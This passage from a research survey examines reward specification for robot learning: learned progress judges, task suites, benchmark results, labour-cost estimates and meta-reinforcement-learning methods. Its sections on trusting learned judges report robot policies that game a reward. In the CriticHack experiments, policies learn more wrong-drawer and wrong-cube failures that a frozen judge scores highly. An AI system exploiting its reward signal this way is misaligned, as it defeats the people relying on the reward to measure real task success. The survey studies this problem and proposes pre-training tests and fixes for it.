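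Neither experiment measured human work. The trials on real robots give a better idea of what remains:

| | Robometer | RynnValue | Robo-Dopamine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training of the judge for each task | None | None | One human demonstration |
| Who or what decides that the task is done | The model | A person | The model, at 95% estimated progress |
| How people specify the task | Instruction | Instruction | Instruction and an image of the goal |

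In RynnValue's trials, an operator recorded whether each attempt succeeded and then reset the scene. The model supplied only the shaping term. Huang and colleagues kept the human label because a model's predictions may be noisy, while the label is a reliable signal of the final goal. Recording the label adds very little work as long as a person has to be there anyway to reset the scene. If robots learn to reset their own scenes, labeling would become the main reason to keep a person there. Robometer's trials show that the human label isn't always necessary.

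Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Robo-Dopamine, the third judge in the table, on more than 3,400 hours of video covering over 350 tasks. The judge compares two moments of an attempt and predicts what share of the remaining task the robot completed between them. Going from 60% to 80% complete, for example, is half of what was left. For each new task, a person gives one demonstration and the researchers fine-tune the judge on the recording. On three real tasks, policies succeeded 85.0% of the time with this step and 63.2% without it. Without it, the judge sometimes rewarded poor actions and penalised good ones.

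One demonstration takes minutes, so this is a large gain for little work. But a sentence alone isn't yet enough to specify a new task for this judge. People also marked the key moments in each training demonstration, and a new demonstration presumably needs the same marks.

Someone should also check the completion threshold for each task. Tan and colleagues count a task as done when the estimated progress reaches 0.95. If the estimate for some task never rises above 0.93, the robot will never receive the reward for finishing. If a near miss scores 0.96, the robot will learn to stop there. One way to check is to record ten successes and ten near misses and compare their scores. At two minutes per attempt, the recording takes 40 minutes per task.

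A camera position that works for one task can fail for the next, so a new task may also require moving the cameras. On 180 attempts at stacking blocks, folding a T-shirt and clearing a desk, Robo-Dopamine classified the outcome correctly 92.8% of the time with several camera views and 83.9% with one. A hand can hide the block it is stacking from a single camera. RynnValue used only cameras that weren't mounted on the arm, and it brought little improvement in online training on a task that involved fitting a box into a drawer. Huang and colleagues think these views didn't show how firmly the gripper held the box or how well it lined up with the drawer. Moving a camera may also mean repeating the threshold check.

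All of this might add up to a few hours per task, which would make the invented figure of 4 hours plausible. That is less work than some other parts of adding a task, such as collecting demonstrations. Huang and colleagues collected about 100 successful ones for each task, mainly to train the policy. With a good general judge, specifying the reward may no longer be the most laborious part.

### What large task suites suggest

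Collections of simulated tasks offer indirect evidence about how much work it takes to specify rewards. If each dense reward takes a lot of work, designers with limited resources should provide fewer of them as their collections grow.

Five suites make a useful comparison. Meta-World and ManiSkill3 (the current version of ManiSkill) have already come up. RLBench is a set of tasks for a simulated arm, with demonstrations generated by a motion planner. BEHAVIOR-1K covers household activities such as cleaning and cooking. MineDojo's tasks are set in the video game Minecraft and don't involve robots.

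| Suite | Tasks | Dense rewards | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 50 | All tasks | Yes, mostly distance thresholds |
| RLBench | 100 | Not a standard part of the suite | Yes, also used as a sparse reward |
| ManiSkill3 | 12 categories of tasks | Some tasks | Yes, also used as a sparse reward |
| BEHAVIOR-1K | 1,000 | Not a standard part of the suite | Yes, as logical conditions |
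| MineDojo | More than 3,000 | A small subset | For about half the tasks |

The larger suites mostly lack dense rewards, and only Meta-World has one for every task. The designers of two suites give difficulty or effort as a reason. MineDojo's designers say that dense rewards took too much work to write for more than a small subset of tasks. Tao, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating GPU Parallelized Robot Simulation and Rendering for Generalizable Embodied AI*, say that where rewards are difficult to design, ManiSkill3 starts from a few demonstrations instead. An algorithm learns a policy from these, and the policy generates many more.

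Designers may also have left out dense rewards because few people would have used them. Tao and colleagues point out that RLBench and OmniGibson, the simulator behind BEHAVIOR-1K, run on ordinary processors and are orders of magnitude slower than simulators that run on graphics chips. This often limits researchers to imitation and motion planning, which don't need dense rewards. Speed probably isn't the whole explanation, since ManiSkill3 is fast enough for reinforcement learning from camera images and still lacks dense rewards for some tasks. But some of those gaps may just be unfinished work. ManiSkill's documentation for the beta release said that some categories had very few tasks or no dense rewards yet, and invited outside contributions.

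The suites also count tasks differently. Meta-World has 50 tasks or 2,500, depending on whether a new goal position counts as a new task. Many of MineDojo's tasks come from templates, so one piece of code can test success for a whole family of them. Tao and colleagues deliberately provided a few examples in each category for users to build on, so the size of their suite is weak evidence of how many tasks they could have built. About half of MineDojo's tasks are creative, such as building a haunted house, and even a success test is hard to define for these.

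In BEHAVIOR-1K, defining success can take less work per task as tasks accumulate, because the logical tests share code. A designer writes code once to check each kind of condition, such as "inside" or "open", and new tests can combine these conditions. For example, a test might require that every plate is inside the cabinet and that the cabinet isn't open. A later test needs new code only if it involves a new kind of condition. A dense reward is harder to assemble this way because its terms also have to guide the robot through the task in a sensible order.

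The comparison therefore fits the view that, as tasks accumulate, each new dense reward still takes a lot of work while each new success test takes less, but five suites with different aims and simulators aren't enough to establish this.

### How to measure the cost

The most direct test would be to log the hours spent on each reward as designers add tasks to a suite. They could work on each task until a standard algorithm reached 90% success, and separately record the time spent writing the reward, measuring its inputs, fixing failures and revising older rewards. They should add the tasks in random order, because starting with the easy ones would make later rewards look more time-consuming.

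A formula from manufacturing could summarise the log:

hours for task n = (hours for task 1) × n^(−b)

If b is 0, every task takes the same amount of work. If b is 0.32, the work per task falls by 20% each time the number of tasks doubles, so if the first reward took 20 hours, the fiftieth would take about 6. A negative b would support the claim that rewards get harder to fit together as their number grows. Several designers should take part, since one person may get faster through practice alone, and practice doesn't carry over to the next person as shared code or a trained model does.

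The same approach works for the other methods. Researchers could repeat Hejna and Sadigh's experiment with 5, 10, 20 and 40 earlier tasks and count the answers each new task needs. For a general reward model, they could log the time people spend on demonstrations, labels, thresholds and cameras before the model passes a fixed test on each new task. An easier start would be to check the public code histories of existing benchmarks, which record how many times developers revised each reward, though not how long they spent.

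## Can a learned judge be trusted as a training signal?

A shared judge saves work only if people don't have to check its scores on every task. All the judges described so far make mistakes, but some have still produced better policies. Whether a judge can be trusted depends on which mistakes it makes and what a policy can learn from them.

### Rare successes and many tasks

Suppose a policy succeeds in 2% of its episodes, and a judge accepts 95% of successes and 5% of failures. Over 10,000 episodes, the numbers are:

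| | Episodes | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 200 | 190 |
| Failures | 9,800 | 490 |
| Total | 10,000 | 680 |

The judge is right 95% of the time, but only 190 of the 680 episodes it rewards, about 28%, are real successes. To raise that share to 90%, the judge could accept only about 0.2% of failures. The problem shrinks as the policy improves, and at a success rate of 20%, about 83% of rewarded episodes would be real successes.

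The harm depends on which failures the judge accepts. If it accepts them at random, a policy that succeeds with probability p has an expected reward of

0.95p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.9p

The expected reward still rises with p, so the best policy stays the same, though the agent needs more episodes to learn it because the reward is noisier. But suppose the robot picked up the wrong object in all 490 accepted failures, and the judge accepts that mistake every time. A policy that always picks up the wrong object then earns 1 per episode, while one that always succeeds earns 0.95. The judge's error rate on failures starts at the same 5%, but it rises as the policy learns to pick up the wrong object.

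Large numbers of tasks make a flaw somewhere likely. If each reward independently has a 2% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that a set of 50 contains at least one is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

The average success rate may not reveal a flaw in one task's reward, since failing completely at one task in 50 lowers the average by only two percentage points. This applies to hand-written rewards too. When the same judge scores every task, the flaws probably aren't independent. A judge that confuses left and right will be wrong on every task where the side matters. A set of 50 tasks may be more likely to have no flaws at all than if the flaws were independent, but a single flaw can spoil many tasks.

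### Does a more accurate judge train a better policy?

The experiment that led Lee and colleagues to choose progress levels over success labels also included policies trained on the simulator's own success signal. These did only slightly better than the policies trained on learned progress scores. The simulator's signal was also binary, so the learned success labels didn't do worse because they were binary. They may have done worse because a wrong success label changes the reward by its whole range, while confusing two neighbouring levels of progress changes it by a quarter of its range.

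They then measured the average error on held-out episodes of the original model and of versions of the progress judge from different points in its training. They used each of these models to train policies on three tasks until performance levelled off. The correlation between accuracy and policy performance was 0.83, so differences in accuracy account for about 69% of the variation in performance.

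This is good evidence that inaccurate judges train worse policies, but weaker evidence that a low average error makes a judge safe to train against. The held-out episodes were a fixed set, so they didn't include new behavior a policy might learn to get higher scores from the judge. An average also counts every mistake equally, so a judge that always accepts the wrong object can still have a low average error if few test episodes involve the wrong object.

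Success in training doesn't show that a learned judge can be trusted either. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that a policy can improve even when the reward doesn't accurately measure progress. The policy's performance also depends on how the agent explores, how the policy is built and how the scene is reset.

### A benchmark of real failures

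Liang, Lin and colleagues released RRM-Bench-1K, a more direct test of judges, with their November 2026 survey. It has 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks, with five types of robot and up to three cameras. Trained policies controlled the robots, so the failures arose naturally. Annotators marked when a robot completed, failed or undid part of a task, and a program turned these marks into a progress score that can fall as well as rise.

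Four groups of videos, called contrast suites, separate doing the task from things that usually accompany it:

| Suite | What it separates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action–Effect | A motion and its effect | The robot presses a switch, but the switch doesn't flip |
| Semantic/Ordered Constraint | A well-executed action and the correct one | The robot places an object neatly in the wrong spot |
| Persistence/Reversal | A result achieved and a result that lasts | The robot puts books on a shelf, then knocks the shelf over |
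| Visibility | What happened and what the camera shows | The robot places an object outside the camera's view |

The researchers tested 27 evaluators. Nineteen were specialised judges (including Robometer, RoboReward and RynnValue), seven were general-purpose vision-language models, and one was a model that assigns probabilities to fixed answers.

The best judges were good at comparing finished attempts. For 28 tasks where some attempts got further than others, the researchers checked whether the attempt that a judge gave the highest final score was the most complete. GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, was right in 85% of cases, and Flora-Rewarder, a specialised judge, in 75%. Choosing at random would be right in 44% of cases, and TOPReward, another specialised judge, was right in only 38%.

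They also measured false credit on 34 failed attempts from the first two suites, counting a failure as falsely credited if its final score reached the median for completed attempts at the same task. The rate was 3% for Flora-Rewarder, 6% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 9% for Robometer, but 50% for VLAC-Cut and 72% for VLAC-8B, two other specialised judges. The difference between 3% and 9% is only two attempts, but the difference between the best and worst judges is far too large to be due to chance.

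### Noticing lost progress

A reward given at every step has to fall when the robot undoes its work. To test this, Liang, Lin and colleagues sampled one frame per second and looked at the 17,381 intervals in which the true state of the task changed. Progress fell in 1,702 of them, or 9.8%. A judge's precision is the share of its predicted falls that were real, and its recall is the share of real falls it predicted. The falling-progress F1 score combines the two:

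F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It is 1 for a perfect judge, and it is low if either part is low.

| Judge, using one camera | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, best general-purpose model | 0.736 | 0.244 | 0.366 |
| VLAC-Cut, best specialised judge | 0.276 | 0.268 | 0.272 |
| Robometer | 0.181 | 0.263 | 0.214 |
| Predicting a fall every time | 0.098 | 1 | 0.178 |
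| RoboReward | 0.209 | 0.044 | 0.072 |

The fourth row is a calculated baseline, and several specialised judges score barely above it or below it. Even the best model missed three quarters of the falls in progress, although GPT-6.1 Sol ran at low reasoning effort, so general-purpose models may be able to do better. The median specialised judge also predicted a fall in a quarter of the intervals in which progress rose, so a policy trained on changes in that judge's score would often lose reward for making progress.

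RoboReward's low score comes mostly from its five-level scale, which is too coarse to register small changes. Its output stayed the same in 73% of the intervals.

The judges also detected some kinds of fall more often than others. General-purpose models predicted a fall much more often than usual after the robot dropped something, but hardly more often than usual after it put an object in the wrong place. Robometer and some other specialised judges did better on wrong placements, though none detected more than half of them. Unlike a drop, a wrong placement looks like progress to anyone who doesn't check the instruction.

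Robometer does well on the correlation between predicted progress and time in successful videos, but that correlation doesn't measure any of this, because a model that ignored the video and output only the elapsed time would score a perfect 1.

Training a learned judge on real mistakes might help. In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,156 episodes of a robot handling parcels and scanning medicine bottles. Every episode ends in success, but in 263 of them the robot makes a mistake, such as grasping nothing or dropping an object, and then recovers. People marked the frames in which each mistake happened.

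The REMORA model uses a memory of earlier frames and gives a probability to each of 201 levels of progress. It then outputs the likely level closest to its previous estimate rather than the average, because if a frame fits 30% and 70% equally well, the average is 50%, which fits neither. On the bottle task, its estimates were off by 3.3 percentage points on average, compared with 6.0 when the researchers took the median of the same probabilities. SARM, an earlier model, was off by 3.5 points but was slightly better at putting the moments of an episode in order.

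These errors are small, but mistakes take up only about 3% of the labelled frames in the bottle task, so the averages mostly reflect ordinary progress. The labels during a mistake also come from a formula, which lowers progress no faster than it had been rising. Wang and colleagues trained a separate model for each task and didn't use either to train a policy. Their results suggest that a judge can learn to follow setbacks in a familiar task, but don't show that one judge could do this for many new tasks.

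### What the camera doesn't show

More than a third of the videos in RRM-Bench-1K show only part of the evidence needed to judge the task, or none of it. Liang, Lin and colleagues found that 24 of 26 evaluators did worse on these videos than on clearer views of the same attempts. None of the evaluators could report that a video didn't show enough to judge the attempt.

For the general-purpose models, this is partly a result of how the researchers asked. In one version of the test, they gave the models two frames and required an answer of +1 or −1, with no option for "can't tell". On 22 videos that showed nothing of the task, six of the seven models answered +1 between 55% and 99% of the time. In the other version, the researchers gave the models the whole video and asked for a percentage for each frame. These estimates stayed almost constant, which is sensible. A prompt that allowed "can't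 tell" might work better still, but the specialised judges would need a new kind of output.

More cameras also help. On a subset of the videos, GPT-6.1 Sol's falling-progress F1 rose from 0.348 with one view to 0.514 with three. Some of the missed drops in progress were therefore hard to see from one camera.

The wording of an instruction can also affect the score. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests reward models on paraphrased instructions and finds that the same attempt can receive contradictory rewards. If a single sentence specifies the task, two people who word it differently could train different behaviour.

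### Training against a frozen judge

All these tests use recorded videos. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a policy trains on a judge's scores. A simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The starting policy opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of episodes. In another 14.1%, it failed and pulled the upper drawer further open. The researchers trained this policy with different rewards, keeping each judge frozen so that its scoring didn't change during training.

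| Reward | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator's measure of completion | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |

The success rate alone would suggest that Robometer was working. The judge also looked accurate beforehand, scoring a random successful episode above a random failed one 85% of the time. But when the failed episode involves the wrong drawer, this drops to 54%, barely better than chance. The overall figure doesn't reveal this weakness because most failures accomplish little and are easy to recognise.

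The policies behaved the same way on a real arm without further training. Over 120 attempts each, the wrong-drawer rate was 8.3% for the starting policy, 10.0% for policies trained on the simulator's measure and 24.2% for those trained on Robometer.

Luo and colleagues explain this with a formula for training that rewards high scores but penalises moving far from the starting policy. Under the best policy for that objective, the frequency of each kind of episode is proportional to

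old frequency × exp(score / β)

where a smaller β allows larger changes. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 over all episodes, which puts the other failures at about 0.18. If every episode got the average score for its kind and β were 0.5, the formula would give:

| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 30% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 23% |
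| Other failure | 69% | 47% |

The judge scores successes higher than wrong-drawer failures, but both become more common because both score well above the failures they replace. To become more common, wrong-drawer failures only have to outscore the other episodes they can replace.

Researchers can therefore test a judge before training. They record episodes from the starting policy, label the outcomes, score them with the judge and check whether any type of failure scores higher than the episodes it competes with. On a second task, stacking a red cube on a block next to a decoy, Luo's group predicted that training would increase mistakes in one arrangement of the cubes but not in two others. Stacks with the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69% in the first arrangement and fell to zero in the other two. The test correctly predicted the result in all nine of the group's studies, and they made seven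 of those predictions before training.

Each study used 120 to 512 episodes. Labeling them at a minute each would take a person 2 to 8.5 hours, which could double or triple the invented figure of 4 hours per task for a shared judge. The labels also cover only the kinds of failure that someone thought to look for.

Luo's group also found a fix. After each simulated episode, a program moves every object that the instruction doesn't name back to its starting position and renders the images again for Robometer to score. Opening the upper drawer then earns no reward. With this change, success rose by 14.1 points, while wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9. The fix needs a simulator, so it doesn't help a robot that trains only in the real world.

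Luo's group studied only two tasks. Both had an easily confused object close to the right one, and the starting policies already made the mistake fairly often. It is unknown how often these conditions occur across a large set of tasks, but homes and warehouses contain many similar drawers and boxes.

### Careless and unsafe behaviour

A robot can also use the right object and still do the job badly. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compared three judges with people who had scored real robots in RoboArena, the collection that supplied RoboReward's natural failures. The judges were ReWiND, Robo-Dopamine, and GVL, which asks a general-purpose model, here GPT-5, to estimate progress frame by frame. The paper measured how often each judge ranked two attempts at the same task in the same order as the people did, where guessing would give 50%.

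The judges agreed with people 72% to 77% of the time on picking and placing, but only 52% to 62% of the time on tasks that involved using a tool, such as wiping a whiteboard. In a separate test, a robot had to lift a lid with two hands and put it down without touching a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three judges' scores rose throughout. The scores from ReWiND and GVL also kept rising when a robot spilled nuts beside a plate.

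Some of the disagreement may arise because Tian and colleagues summed each judge's scores over all the frames of an attempt. With a progress score, this favours attempts that get most of the way early or take longer, even if they end no better. Summing doesn't explain why the scores rose while the lid was hitting the bowl.

They blame a shortage of examples of bad behaviour, which arises because researchers usually record successes and discard failures. To test this, they gave GVL examples of failure before it scored new attempts. Written descriptions of the failures made little difference, but adding videos improved accuracy by about 8% on the simpler tasks. Adding frame-by-frame scores for those videos improved it by about 10% on pouring and tool use.

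A rival explanation is that cameras can't show force or grip, so the judge lacks information it needs. Tian and colleagues reply that people scored the same behaviour without feeling those forces either. Touch sensors have helped in other experiments, but they wouldn't fix a judge that ignores a visible collision.

### Choosing finished episodes needs less accuracy

Defenders of learned judges can reply that a developer can have the robot make many attempts, then train a policy to imitate only those with the highest final scores. The policy that made the attempts wasn't trained to raise the judge's scores, so it had no chance to learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

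Liang, Lin and colleagues kept the 10% of attempts in RRM-Bench-1K that each judge scored highest. All of Robometer's selections were complete successes, as were 93% of RoboReward's, compared with 47% of a random selection. RoboReward therefore filters attempts very well, even though it has the lowest falling-progress score of the specialised judges.

But nearly half of the attempts in that test were successful. If only 2% succeed, at most 20% of the top-scoring 10% can be successes, however good the judge is. The developer would have to keep far fewer attempts, and a few high-scoring failures would then make up a large share of those kept.

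Filtering doesn't protect against a judge's consistent mistakes either. Luo and colleagues found that Robometer's success test accepted 89% of wrong-drawer failures and 73% of successes on a set of drawer episodes. If those rates held for their starting policy, a filter based on that test would keep about as many wrong-drawer failures as successes. Training each new policy on the last one's accepted attempts would gradually bring back the pressure that filtering was meant to avoid.

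A judge can also guide learning while a person or a reliable test decides whether the task succeeded. RynnValue's trials on real robots worked this way. They used the judge's score only for potential-based shaping, so the judge's mistakes should mostly just slow learning. This is probably the safest way to give a step-by-step reward with today's judges, but it needs a trustworthy success label for every episode.

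### What would settle the question

The real-robot training runs in RoboReward and Robometer were short and covered few tasks. A policy may need to train for much longer than that to find a judge's weak points. The policies in *CriticHack* trained for 5,040 episodes per run, but only in simulation.

A convincing test would use at least 50 tasks that the judge has never seen and continue training well after the success rate levels off. At regular intervals, people would watch a sample of episodes and label each one as a success, a wrong-object error, unsafe behaviour or another failure. A second group of policies would train on success labels from people, to show which failures come from the judge and which from the learning algorithm. If the judge's average score kept rising while the human-labelled success rate did not, the policy would be exploiting the judge.

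This would require people to watch 25,000 episodes, with 100 per task at each of five checkpoints. At a minute each, that would take about 420 hours, and the comparison group would take as long again. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed roughly 150 ways of checking robot behaviour, from human observers to formal rules, and concluded that each involves a trade-off.

Even if none of the 50 tasks revealed a serious flaw, the rate of serious flaws could still be as high as 6% per task, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 2% would take about 150 tasks with no serious flaws. Researchers could start by running the pre-training test from *CriticHack* on all the tasks, since it requires no training, and spend the first long runs on the tasks where it predicts problems.

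## Would more tasks bring the generalization that meta-learning promises?

Meta-reinforcement learning still needs a reward for every practice task and for the new task. However, after practising on enough tasks, a robot might pick up the next one in a few episodes.

Suppose a robot trained with meta-RL faces a half-open drawer, with no task label or goal position to show whether to open or close it. The robot has to act and see how the reward changes. If the reward rises when it pulls, people want the drawer open. The reward is still a score to maximise, as it was in training, but on a new task it is also the agent's main evidence of what people want.

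McLean and colleagues allow ten adaptation episodes, which contain about 5,000 steps in total, and the simulator supplies a reward at every step. On a real robot, a person could easily label ten episodes as successes or failures, but those labels would be a sparse reward.

### How RL² and MAML use rewards

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) put the learning inside a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory from one step to the next. At each step, the network receives the current state, its last action, the reward for that action, and a flag that marks the end of an episode. It keeps its memory across several episodes of one task and clears it before the next task.

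An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm slowly adjusts the network's weights to maximise the total reward over all the episodes of a task. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this objective gives the agent a reason to explore early, because what it finds can earn more reward in later episodes. In one of Duan and colleagues' experiments, the agent had to find a target in a maze that stayed the same between episodes, so the best strategy was to search in the first episode and go straight to the target in the second. On a new task the weights no longer change, so all the learning happens in the network's memory.

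Duan and colleagues also tested the method on slot machines with unknown odds. With 10 machines and 100 pulls, the network won 83.5 times on average, compared with 82.8 for a leading hand-designed strategy. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, the network averaged 438.9 wins and the hand-designed strategy 463.7.

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced MAML, which looks for starting weights that a little ordinary training can adapt to any task. For each training task i:

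1. The policy with starting weights θ runs for a few episodes and collects rewards.
2. The program takes a learning step on those rewards, θ′ᵢ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ), where Lᵢ is the negative of the expected total reward and α is the step size.
3. The updated policy runs for more episodes and collects rewards again.
4. The program changes θ to reduce the sum of Lᵢ(θ′ᵢ) over the training tasks.

On a new task, only the first two steps remain. (Hejna and Sadigh used the same idea to adapt a reward network instead of a policy.)

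With sparse rewards, the second step can fail completely. Gupta, Eysenbach and colleagues point out in *Unsupervised Meta-Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that MAML's update is zero until the agent finds some reward. If the starting policy succeeds in 5% of episodes on a new task, ten episodes have a 60% chance of containing no success, in which case the policy stays unchanged. RL² can do better in principle because its memory also records what the agent has tried, so an agent that found nothing in one corner of the maze can search another.

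### Reward scale enters by a second route

McLean and colleagues trained MAML and RL² on Meta-World's V1 rewards, which differ widely in scale between tasks, and on the more uniform V2 rewards. MAML did about equally well with either set. RL² matched MAML with V2 but did much worse with V1.

In multi-task training, unequal rewards cause problems mainly through the shared critic. Instead of a shared critic, these versions of MAML and RL² fitted a simple linear function to each batch of episodes, which adjusts to the scale of the returns. McLean and colleagues think RL² suffered because its network received the raw rewards as input. A reward of 1,200 would be fed in alongside positions that are mostly fractions of a metre.

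They didn't test a version with rescaled inputs, but the problem looks fairly easy to fix. A designer could pass every reward through a function that compresses large numbers. Rescaling by the task's history, as PopArt does, is less suitable because the agent has no history on a new task. It can't tell whether a first reward of 5 is half the maximum or almost nothing.

### From ten tasks to 45

In the 2021 version of their Meta-World paper, Yu and colleagues tested three methods on ML10 and ML45. One of them, PEARL, summarises the agent's experience as numbers that describe the task.

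| Method | ML10, training tasks | ML10, new tasks | ML45, training tasks | ML45, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 44.4% | 31.6% | 40.7% | 39.9% |
| RL² | 86.9% | 35.8% | 70% | 33.3% |
| PEARL | 23.2% | 13% | 14.5% | 22% |

These are averages of the methods' maximum success rates, so they somewhat overstate performance. With more training tasks, MAML and PEARL did 8 to 9 points better on new tasks, and RL² did slightly worse. But ML45 also holds out a different five tasks, which may be easier or harder.

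In 2025, McLean and colleagues added ML25, a task set between ML10 and ML45 in size, and found that MAML performed about the same on all three. Newer methods haven't clearly solved the problem either. *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (2025) compares seven methods on ML10. On two of the new tasks, closing a door and opening a drawer, MAML and RL² ranked ahead of four later methods, though the paper's own method came first or a close second. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, one way of adapting the agent kept improving over 25 episodes on ML45's training tasks, but its success on the five new tasks stayed near zero.

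These results suggest that a shortage of usable rewards is not the only limit. Every task in ML45 has a dense reward that people wrote and tested, and the simulator supplies exact values for the reward's inputs. If usable rewards were all that was missing, going from 10 such tasks to 45 should have helped noticeably.

A method that doesn't use rewards has a similar gap between training tasks and new ones, which better rewards can't close. *Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation* (2026) trains on demonstrations and then fine-tunes on a few demonstrations of each new task. The method's success rate was 87.2% on ML10's training tasks and 56.8% on new ones. On ML45, the rates were 79.1% and 37.5%.

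But these experiments are also too small to show that more tasks don't help. One problem is the number of test tasks. *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark* (2025) reports MAML's success on each of them after a fairly short training run:

| New task | Success | Closely related training task |
|---|---|---|
| Close a door | 42% | Open a door (80%) |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 20% | Sweep (25%) |
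| Open a drawer | 4% | Close a drawer (55%) |
| Put an object on a shelf | 0% | |
| Pull a lever | 0% | |

The average is 13.2%, and nearly all of it comes from two tasks. With this much variation across only five test tasks, the standard error of the average is about 8 points, as large as MAML's gain from ML10 to ML45.

ML10 and ML45 also have few training tasks for meta-learning. An agent needs only 3.3 bits of information to tell ten tasks apart, and 5.5 bits for 45. It can therefore do well in training by recognising the task and repeating a memorised behaviour, without learning how to learn. RL²'s scores of 86.9% on ML10's training tasks and 35.8% on new ones fit this explanation. MAML, by contrast, succeeded on fewer than half of its attempts even on the training tasks, so it may have had little skill to transfer. McLean and colleagues note that ML10 and ML45 have relatively few kinds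 of task, and they call for benchmarks with a wider range.

Progress is harder to follow because studies use different setups. According to *METTA* (2026), the work it compares itself with usually shows the agent the goal coordinates on ML10 and ML45, whereas McLean and colleagues hide them. An agent that can see the goal has less to learn from the reward.

### Worlds where rules generate the tasks

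If 45 tasks are too few, people could have a program generate the tasks and their rewards together. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, did this at DeepMind with XLand, a simulated 3D world of ramps, floors and simple objects. The designers wrote code for a few relations: near, on, seeing and holding. A goal combines these relations into one or more options, for example "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or see an opponent". The reward at each step is

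r = max over options of (min over the option's conditions of φ)

where φ is 1 if a condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is therefore 1 whenever every condition of at least one option holds.

A small amount of code produces a huge number of goals this way. XLand's objects come in three colours and four shapes, which makes 12 kinds, so the relation "near" alone can apply to 66 pairs of different kinds. A goal that requires one, two or three of these pairs can take 47,971 forms. In the cost model from earlier, the additional human work per task is almost zero. Stooke and colleagues trained agents on about 700,000 games in many different landscapes, and the final agents could earn some reward on every test task that people could solve. The agents' input included a description of the goal but no rewards, so they didn't need rewards to identify a new task.

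*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) extended XLand for meta-RL by adding hidden rules, such as one that replaces a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when they come close together. These rules brought the number of possible tasks to more than 10⁴⁰. The agent, AdA, works like RL² but has a more powerful memory, a type of transformer. It receives its previous reward as input and gets several attempts of 10 to 40 seconds at each task.

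AdA improved with extra attempts on more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players, although lag may have lowered the players' scores. These results are much stronger evidence of fast adaptation than any from ML10 or ML45. But AdA failed at some tasks that people could solve, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another, a situation that almost never occurs in XLand.

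The team also found that agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks scored higher on new tasks than agents trained on a pool of 200 million. The gain was larger for the bigger of two networks and on the harder part of the test set. But the larger pool had 12.5 times as many landscapes and ten times as many games, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered. Adding landscapes is more like moving the goal in Meta-World than adding a new kind of task. The comparison also starts at 200 million tasks, so it doesn't show what happens between 45 and 500 tasks.

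Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to learn from, so the team used automatic methods to select tasks at the edge of the agent's ability. These methods did much better than random selection and help explain how AdA could learn from sparse rewards.

AdA's success may not carry over to a robot that has to work out what people want. AdA receives a description of its goal, so it mainly has to discover how the world works. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) built *XLand-MiniGrid*, a fast grid-world version of AdA's environment that hides both the goal and the rules by default and comes with sets of up to three million tasks. They trained a simple version of RL² and gave it 25 attempts at each test task. Even after a trillion training steps, its results on the most varied set of a million tasks were well below the best possible.

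They then left some types of goal out of training, much as ML10 leaves out whole tasks, and tested the agent on those. The agent still performed much worse in testing than in training on every set, even the least varied. Training on a vast number of tasks therefore doesn't guarantee generalization to a new kind of task. The agent's simple memory may partly explain the gap, since the Adaptive Agents Team found that an ordinary recurrent network couldn't adapt in XLand.

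*Kinetix* (2024) moves closer to robotics by generating physics-based control tasks. It also includes 74 hand-designed levels that test skills such as fine motor control.

All of these rewards are easy to specify because a program can read the simulator's complete state. In a real kitchen, a robot would need a detector for every object and relation, and an error in one detector could corrupt the reward for every task that uses it. Household tasks are also harder to generate. A designer can invent an XLand rule that turns two objects into a third, but to add a new kind of latch, they must simulate how it works. Rules could combine "open" and "inside" into many household goals, as BEHAVIOR-1K's success tests do, but someone would still have to model the cupboards and other objects in those goals.

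### Sharing what stays the same

A robot can also reuse its knowledge of physics. In *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should add more tasks instead of more practice on each one. Their method, EZ-M, learns a shared model that predicts what each action will do, and uses it to plan. Two tasks may require opposite actions in the same situation, which causes conflict in a shared policy. But turning left has the same result in both, so every task provides useful data for the shared model.

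They express the advantage as a formula. Let d_dyn be the number of samples needed to learn the physics and d_rew the number needed to learn one task's reward. For K tasks, the totals are:

- with a shared model: d_dyn + K × d_rew
- learning each task separately: K × (d_dyn + d_rew)

If learning the physics takes 1 million samples and learning each reward takes 50,000 (invented figures), nine tasks need 1.45 million samples with a shared model and 9.45 million without one. With the shared model, the samples per task fall towards d_rew as K grows. Each new task then adds only the samples needed to learn its reward, and that count doesn't include the human work of writing the reward.

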